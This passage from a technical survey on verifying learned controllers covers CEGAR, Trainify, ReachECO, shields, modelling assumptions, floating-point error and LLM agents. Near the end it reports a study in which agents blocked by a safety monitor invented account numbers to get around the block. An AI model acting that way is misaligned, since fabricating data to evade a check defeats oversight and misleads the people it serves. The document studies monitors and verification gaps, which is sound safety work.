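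This loop is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). It must end on a finite system, at the latest when every state is in its own abstract state, but it may go on forever on a continuous one. The sets Rᵢ for a continuous system are also usually over-approximations, so a failure state in Rₙ does not prove that the path is real. A single simulated run that fails does prove it.

### Refining the model during training

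*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines refinement with training. The program divides the state space into boxes and trains the network on boxes instead of single states. The network receives the box's lower and upper limits for every variable, so all states in a box get the same action. To build the model, the program evaluates the network once per box, encloses the possible successor states in a new box and adds a transition to every existing box that the new one overlaps. If a requirement is false, the program halves the box where the violation occurs, resumes training and checks again.

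The requirements A[G ¬fail] and A[F goal] are formulas of ACTL, the part of CTL that uses only the quantifier A and allows negation only on labels. A requirement that passes the check therefore also holds in the real system, provided that the boxes enclose every successor.

Trainify splits boxes without checking whether the counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that checking would require a replay from the exact initial state, which the abstraction hides. Splitting helps in either case because the controller changes along with the model. It may remove a false alarm, or it may correct a real mistake by letting the network choose different actions in the two halves.

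The program splits only the variables that occur in the formula, to keep the number of boxes down. This rule would not work for the tank. The label "fail" depends on the water level, so the program would split only that variable, but H and H′ differ only in the valve. If the first partition merges them, no split of the water level separates them. The merged state can lead to F under either action, and a double fill at L leads into it, so no policy would pass the check.

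Jin and colleagues tested the program on six standard control problems, with one or two networks for each. They also trained networks of the same size in the usual way and tried to verify them with Verisig 2.0, a leading tool at the time. Each combination of a network and a requirement counts as one case:

| Problem | Requirements | Trainify | Verisig 2.0, usual training | Violations in simulation, usual training |
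|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | reach the top; keep a minimum speed near one position | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Pendulum | keep the angle within 90 degrees | 1 of 1 | not supported | 0 |
| Pole on a cart | keep the cart and pole within limits for n steps | 1 of 1 | not supported | 12 |
| B1, a nonlinear system | reach a target; stay in a region | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| B2, a nonlinear system | reach a target; stay in a region until then | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50 |
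| Cart on a spring | stay in a region for n steps | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

Simulation found no violations in the networks from Trainify. Six of Verisig's eight failures occurred because it did not support the requirement, so the comparison shows mainly that Trainify could check more kinds of formulas. Trainify was also much less sensitive to network size. For the hill problem with two layers of 200 neurons, an average check took 29 seconds with Trainify and 3,709 seconds with Verisig. Trainify's average reward was lower than that of ordinary training in only two of ten cases, and only slightly.

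A worked example in the paper shows how easily an enclosure can miss reachable values. A car has a position p between 0 and 0.2 and a speed between 0 and 0.02. In one step, the controller adds 0.001 to the speed and gravity subtracts 0.0025 · cos(3p). The paper gives a range of −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the new speed, but a car that starts at 0.2 with speed 0.02 reaches a speed of about 0.0189. If the software made the same mistake, the model would omit a transition the car can make, and a proof about the model would not carry over to the car.

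### Finding the decision that caused the failure

If a failure is real, the obvious repair of forbidding the last action before it may come too late, as Kresse and colleagues point out. For example, a car that has not yet hit anything may already be approaching an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision.

The same can happen in a variant of the tank where double fills are impossible, but filling at M sometimes jams the valve and leads to H′ instead of H. A policy that fills at L and M and drains at H can follow the path L, M, H′, F. Changing the action at H′ does not help, since both actions lead to F, so the policy has to drain at M instead. H′ and F belong to the losing set, the states from which no choice of actions can rule out failure.

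ReachECO, the repair procedure of Kresse and colleagues, searches for this earlier decision. It propagates boxes forward one control step at a time. A box passes a step if the motion up to the next decision avoids failure and the successors avoid every state already known to be losing. When a box fails, ReachECO looks for another action that keeps it safe for one step. If there is none, ReachECO goes back to the preceding box and looks for a way to stay safe for two steps, then to the box before that for three steps, and so on.

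In the tank variant, ReachECO finds no safe action at H′ and adds that state to the losing set. It then goes back to M, where draining leads to L and the next fill leads back to M, so the policy can stay safe for two steps. For longer periods, the search resembles a game in which ReachECO picks an action and must again find a safe action for every box that can follow.

To save time, ReachECO merges boxes that lie in the same cell of the controller, which can cause false alarms. When a merged box fails, the program repeats the step from the box's recorded predecessors without merging. If the failure disappears, the program does not change the controller and stops merging boxes at that point. This replay detects false alarms caused by merging, but not those caused by the enclosures.

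### Combining repairs

The repaired controller must take one fixed action in each cell, but different failures may require different actions in the same cell, such as steering a car left for one failure and right for another. ReachECO therefore stores every safe continuation it finds for each failure. A constraint solver then searches for a single controller that follows at least one stored continuation for each failure, preferring controllers close to the original.

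If no such controller exists, ReachECO goes further back in time for some of the conflicting repairs. It cannot go back beyond the initial states, so if repairs that begin there conflict, it returns "unknown". After a successful repair, it resumes the forward check at the earliest step the change could affect.

The paper proves three theorems about the procedure:

- **Soundness.** Every controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the chosen number of steps, or for all time if the reachable sets stop growing. The proof assumes that the boxes enclose every possible motion. The equations of motion contain no disturbances, so the theorem does not cover gusts of wind or sensor errors.
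- **Termination.** The procedure always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. The main reason is that each new repair rules out the controller that has just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers to rule out.
- **Completeness.** If some controller with the same cells and actions passes the check from every initial box, ReachECO finds a controller that it can certify. This requires trying every action at every step, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". With a shorter list of candidate actions, the guarantee covers only repairs that the list allows.

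The theorem guarantees completeness only relative to the boxes, so a safe controller can still fail the check because the boxes are too coarse.

### Results on three benchmarks

The controllers in the experiments are Boolean circuits, which makes it possible to add a repair as a small extra circuit that leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged. The second column gives the share of sampled runs from the verified starting region that were unsafe before the repair:

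| Problem | Unsafe runs before repair | Time for check and repair | Part of the controller changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car, 5 controllers | 12% to 33% | 19 s on average | 13% of states on average |
| Spacecraft docking, 3 controllers | 0%, 0% and 24% | 15, 23 and 65 min | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Steer past two obstacles, 1 controller | 0% | 42 s | 39 cells |

The proofs for the car-following problem cover all time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because training penalised every collision by 2,000 points. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues gave a conventional network 200,000 further training steps with a reward for keeping its distance, but none of five attempts produced a controller that avoided all collisions in tests. The problem is simplified, however, because the car in front keeps a constant speed and the controlled car can brake at 100 metres per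 second squared, about ten times what an ordinary car can do.

Storing losing states made repair much faster. In a smaller version of this problem, repair took 163 seconds without them, 29 seconds when ReachECO collected them as it ran, and 3 seconds when it started with the whole losing set.

In the 2025 edition of the control-system competition described earlier, no tool could verify the spacecraft docking problem for all of its starting states. ReachECO certified its controllers from a larger set of starting states and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it docked. The results are not directly comparable, because ReachECO used its own cell-based controllers instead of the competition's network. Its proof also does not cover what happens after the spacecraft docks safely, because a run counts as finished at that point.

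In the obstacle problem, 1,000 sampled runs showed no failure, yet the check failed at the third step. Some of the 39 changed cells lie in regions that the sampled runs almost never visit. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the failures there were rare or came from the over-approximation. When a local repair takes this little effort, a developer can reasonably make it without settling that question, though this may change a controller that was already safe.

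### Repairing a network's weights

Editing the weights of an ordinary network can change its actions anywhere. This is what happened in Gross's study, mentioned in the first section, when a language model's edits broke a safety requirement. The requirement was that a taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel:

```
P≥1[ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ]
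```

Before the edits, the network satisfied this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, because its mistakes did not affect the runs that the taxi took. The edits raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The model has 6,880 states, so the remaining 1.6% could amount to about a hundred mistakes, and a single mistake on the taxi's route is enough to cause this failure.

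Gross's program then gave the language model the probability Storm had computed, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states, and one simulated run. The program did not mark the states that caused the violation, so the language model had to infer them from the PRISM code. The language model's next edit restored the probability to 1.

This was the only one of 24 runs in which Storm's feedback led to a repair. In the other 23, the network already met its requirement when Storm first checked it at this stage. The study is therefore weak evidence that language models can reliably repair networks from such feedback. It is much better evidence that developers should repeat the check after every edit, because a single example shows that an edit can improve nearly all of a network's choices and still break a requirement.

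A controller should also be checked again when its task changes. Gross checked six networks on three jobs. The networks had been written for the first two jobs and completed both with probability 1, but two of the networks completed the third with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this because it stopped after the second job.

### Replacing actions at run time

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and add a shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. Shields are typically large tables of the allowed actions in each state, as Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. Keeping its speed would take it to position 5, where braking could no longer prevent a collision. The shield therefore allows only braking at position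 3.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that computes such tables from a PRISM model. The risk of action a in state s is:

```
risk(s, a)  =  Σ Tr(s, a)(s′) · (lowest failure probability any policy can achieve from s′)
```

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. It can either show the controller the allowed actions before each choice or replace a forbidden action after the controller chooses it.

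With δ = 0, this is a classical shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that, within the assumed model, such a shield keeps the system out of failure states if it starts in a safe state. It also never interferes with a policy that already satisfies the invariant. For the original tank, it allows only "fill" at L and only "drain" at M and H, so it turns every policy into the repaired one.

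A positive threshold δ permits more actions but does not guarantee that the failure probability of a whole run stays below δ. In the tank, let δ be 10⁻⁵. Filling at M has a risk of only ε = 10⁻⁶, because the policy could drain from then on, so the shield allows it every time. A policy that always fills at M and drains at H overflows within 100 steps with probability about 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the threshold, and with probability 1 in the long run. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields enforce the chosen threshold, but this is true only of each individual decision. In their own tests with positive thresholds, a few violations still occurred.

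Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a probability bound and allow every policy that meets it. Suppose the permitted failure probability is 0.5 and a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room meets the bound, but a policy that chooses it in both always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the room the robot has entered. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it allows the policy that always fails, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the bound.

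In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get around this limit by requiring the policy to assign a failure budget to every possible next state with each action. In the coin toss, it could assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which average to the permitted 0.5. The shield can then determine what the policy may do in the room it did not enter.

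### Checking the shielded system

A policy with a shield is a new policy, so the developer has to build its induced chain and check it like any other. If the shield has a memory, such as a remaining budget, the memory belongs in the state. Four parts need particular attention:

- **The task.** A shield can prevent a controller from doing its job. The eager tank policy reaches H within two steps almost every time, but behind the classical shield it needs about two million steps on average.
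- **The fallback.** In H′, no action is safe, and the software of Pranger and Könighofer then chooses among the least risky ones. If the system can start in such a state, the shield cannot make the invariant true.
- **The translation of sensor readings.** The developer has to write a function that assigns each reading to a state of the model. If a faulty sensor reports L when the water is at H, the shield allows only "fill" and causes the overflow itself.
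- **The shield's model.** If the model lacks a dangerous transition, the shield does not guard against it, and a check on the same model does not reveal the gap. The shielded policies that wrongly passed in the study by Le and colleagues had a similar problem.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues account for uncertainty about the model's probabilities by using recorded transitions to estimate a set of possible values for each one. Their shield must keep the system within its failure limit even for the worst values in these sets. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the claim that the sets contain the true probabilities. In their experiments, a shield based on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement.

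## Assumptions that a true verdict does not test

Bacci and Parker define what they check by five items: the policy, a model of the environment, a model of the controller's faults, the initial states and the failure states. A model checker does not test whether these are correct. If one is wrong, the real machine may fail even though the developer has proved A[G ¬fail] on a sound abstraction of the system.

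### Harms without a label

In the tank model, only overflow is labelled "fail". Suppose the outlet empties into a sump in the cellar, and the sump's pump can clear 20 drains an hour. The repaired policy drains every second minute, or 30 times an hour, so the cellar eventually floods while A[G ¬fail] remains true. The model has no variable for the water in the sump, and the developer would have to add one before the label could cover this flood.

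The model checker does not detect this mistake. The earlier test for labels that are never true also misses it, since the label for overflow works as intended. The people who run the plant are more likely to notice it if someone asks them to list the harms they worry about and then names the variable that records each one. Accident records also help, because a label that stays false throughout a recorded accident does not cover that accident.

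Letting a language model write the formal description adds another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for agents built on language models, and cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. GPT-4o is an old model and these were not safety formulas, so the percentages may not apply to current practice. But they show that a formula the model checker accepts may still express the wrong requirement.

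### Starting states and disturbances

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verifies neural networks that steer a small racing car through a corridor. The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. The proofs cover seven seconds and assume that the car starts within a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor, drives with constant throttle and meets only right-angle turns. They do not apply to a car that starts 15 centimetres off centre, although it may well be safe.

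A program can check whether the actual starting state is in the initial set and prevent the machine from starting if it is not. This check takes little computation, but it depends on the sensors being right.

A controller needs a safety margin in case disturbances are larger than the proof assumes. The drone whose controller corrects half of its deviation at each step is safe with gusts of up to 2 metres. With gusts of up to g metres, it stays within 2g metres of the centre line. The walls are 6 metres from that line, so the drone is safe for any g up to 3. Gusts of 3.1 metres can push it into a wall: five in the same direction take it to 3.1, 4.65, 5.43, 5.81 and 6.01 metres from the centre line.

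A developer can find this limit by repeating the proof with larger disturbances until it fails. "Safe for gusts of up to 3 metres" is a more useful result than "safe for gusts of up to 2 metres", because the operator can compare it with wind measurements. A single gust of 3.1 metres won't normally crash the drone, so an operator who logs gusts as well as crashes will probably discover a wrong assumption before it causes damage.

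### Between two readings

The tank model describes the water level only when the controller reads it, once a minute. Suppose the marks for L, M and H are at 30, 60 and 90 centimetres, and the rim is at 100. An ordinary fill adds 30 centimetres in a minute and a double fill adds 60. The inlet takes 20 seconds to close, and the outlet opens only after that and lowers the water to the next mark.

Now a double fill takes the water from L to H. The repaired policy chooses "drain", but water keeps flowing in at 1 centimetre per second for another 20 seconds. The water reaches the rim after 10 seconds and spills for 10 more. Then the outlet opens, and by the next reading the water is at M. The controller has recorded 30, 90 and 60 centimetres, which correspond to the path L, H, M. The model contains this path, and no state on it is labelled "fail".

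The symptom is a wet floor with no high reading in the log. A float switch at the rim that stays on once water touches it would show whether the water had reached that level.

To fix the model, the developer has to count a step as a failure if the water can reach the rim at any time during it, as Kresse and colleagues do when they enclose all the states between two decisions. The crudest bound on the rise is the fastest rate times the interval, or 60 centimetres. This is safe but useless here, because it would rule out every reading above 40 centimetres, including M. The closing time of the valve gives a better bound of 20 centimetres. With this bound, the water can rise from H to 110 centimetres, so "drain" at H has to lead to F.

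With this correction, A[G ¬fail] is false for every policy, including the repaired one, because "fill" is the only action at L and can lead to H. More training can't solve the problem, but an inlet valve that closes in less than ten seconds can.

### What the sensors report

The racing car measures its distance from the walls with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays. In the model, the car's position determines each measurement exactly. In the real corridor, some surfaces reflected the rays away, and *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the car perceives such reflections as gaps in its surroundings.

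Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks that received 21 rays each, using two learning algorithms called DDPG and TD3. Their verification tool proved seven of them safe. Each network then drove ten times through a real corridor with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the surfaces uncovered. These are the numbers of runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
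|---|---|---|
| Two with a proof, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five with a proof, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One of the networks with a proof crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces uncovered. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. Their results support this only weakly, because the networks without a proof did just as well under that condition. A missing proof may only mean that the tool ran out of time. With the surfaces uncovered, the choice of learning algorithm seems to have mattered more than whether a network had a proof.

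The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. The next step would be to add missing rays to the model and repeat the proof, but the team could not train a network that worked despite them. The proof would also have been much harder, because if any five of 21 rays can fail, there are 20,349 combinations at every reading. Verification was already difficult with more than about 40 working rays, and a full scan has 1,081.

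A developer can look for this problem by driving the machine in the building where it will work, measuring its position independently and comparing each sensor reading with the one the model predicts. Ten runs were enough to expose the reflections. Detecting rarer sensor faults requires more runs or an engineer who knows how the sensor fails.

### Rounding

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, so a proof that relies on the function never decreasing does not apply to the program.

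The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so even a deterministic policy can produce different outputs for the same input.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can defeat a proof. They used a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which proved for a given image that no small change to the pixels could alter an image classifier's answer. They adjusted the brightness of the image until the proof only just succeeded, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added random noise of about 10⁻⁷ per pixel. They tried this on 64 images with five software implementations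 of the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a change that altered the answer despite the proof. One implementation failed for 8 of the 64 images and another for 32.

These were classifiers rather than controllers, and the inputs came from a deliberate search. A controller will seldom meet such an input by chance. The risk is greater where an attacker can influence the inputs or supply the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and used these networks to mislead every verifier they tested.

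Verifying the deployed program itself would avoid the problem, but software verifiers aren't ready for this. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

A more practical approach is to prove that the system stays safe despite errors up to some bound, and then to show that the program's errors are smaller than that bound. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that drives towards a wall. If p is the distance to the wall and T the time between decisions, the robot may choose any forward speed v with T · v ≤ p. In exact arithmetic, it never hits the wall. But when p is close to 0, even the slightest excess speed causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot reverse and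 the errors accumulate.

Once the robot is allowed to reverse, a safe controller exists. Teuber and colleagues proved one safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the chosen speed. They then generated code for it with a guaranteed error below that bound, using numbers of at most 17 bits. For a cruise-control network with 256 neurons, allowing for errors raised the proof time from two minutes to nine. It also exposed a weakness in an earlier safety proof, which assumed that the car brakes with exactly its maximum force. Teuber and colleagues prove safety for unlimited time, but their method requires a control strategy already proven safe. They cite recent work showing that programs can construct such strategies.

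### Controllers that remember

Suppose a controller drains a tank on its first 99 visits to the visible state M and fills it on the hundredth. M then has no single distribution over next states, because the distribution depends on the number of earlier visits. A search that evaluates the policy only once at M gets "drain" and reports that the invariant is true, even though the real controller can overflow the tank after 200 steps.

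Adding the visit count to the state solves the problem but makes the model up to 100 times as large. If the controller's action depends on everything it has seen, the state must include the whole history. With three visible levels, there are up to 3³⁰ histories of 30 readings, or about 200 trillion.

For a language model, the history is the preceding text, up to a maximum length called the context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that such a model is a finite Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit into the window. A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens has roughly Tᴷ states. For GPT-3 (2020), whose window is short by today's standards, they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions.

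Most of these texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones at about T · bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the number of plausible next tokens. With b = 10 and a window of 2,048 tokens, this is more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. Checking only the meaningful texts would not be enough to verify an invariant, which must also hold for implausible texts because they are still possible.

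Reachability is a bigger obstacle than the size of the chain. In the analysis of Zekri and colleagues, any text that fills the context window can eventually lead to any other such text with positive probability. So if some text of that length triggers a harmful action and nothing filters the output, A[G ¬fail] is false, and this can be established without a search.

A developer who needs an invariant therefore has to put a conventional program between the language model and its tools, and verify that program. The model's output becomes an unresolved choice, like the operator's second inlet in an earlier section, and the program must prevent failure whatever the output is. AgentVerify, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, works this way. The proof covers only the actions that pass through the program. If the program's decisions depend on files or databases in which the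 agent stores notes, those are also part of the state.

Research on such agents is at an early stage. According to the survey, the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic programming tasks may take hundreds. Tools that analyse an agent before it runs need a finite workflow written in advance, but most deployed agents plan as they go. Monitors that check each action at run time are the most mature option, though their guarantees cover only one or a few steps. ProbGuard is the only one of the 38 studies that uses probabilistic model checking, and the survey mentions another outside that group.

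Blocking individual actions may also keep agents from doing much useful work. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented account numbers to get around the block. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study with two small models.

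### After the controller changes

A verdict applies to one policy. Kresse and colleagues point out that retraining changes a policy globally and may introduce new failures, even when it is meant to remove one. The faulty and repaired tank policies differ in a single state, which is enough to reverse the verdict. Changes to the fallback rule, the numerical precision or the way a random policy draws its actions can also reverse the verdict. An update to a language model hosted by another company can do the same, and the developer may not notice it.

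The old proof can make the new check faster. If it produced an inductive invariant, such as {L, M, H} for the tank, the developer can test whether the new policy ever leaves that set in one step. For the tank, this means evaluating the policy in three states. The new policy is safe if no step leaves the set. Otherwise it may still be safe, but the developer needs a full check to find out. A controller that keeps learning in operation needs this test after every update.

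To make sure the machine runs the policy that passed, the developer can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and code with the proof, and have the machine compare fingerprints when it starts.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who reads that a controller "never" fails can ask:

1. Does "never" mean on every path and for all time, for a fixed number of steps, or only in the tests so far?
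2. Which states count as failures, who chose them, and which past accidents would they have missed?
3. Where may the machine start, and what prevents it from starting anywhere else?
4. How large a disturbance does the proof allow, and at what size does the proof break down?
5. Can the system fail and recover between two readings? Does the model include the delays of valves, brakes and motors?
6. Does the policy in the model receive the true state or a sensor reading, and which wrong readings does the model allow?
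7. Did the check run the deployed code on the deployed hardware? If not, what bounds the difference?
8. Does the controller remember anything, and is all of it part of the state?
9. Has anyone compared recorded steps of the real machine with the model, and did the model allow every one of them?
10. Does the same check reject a controller with a known fault?
11. Which version of the controller passed, and who repeats the check after an update?
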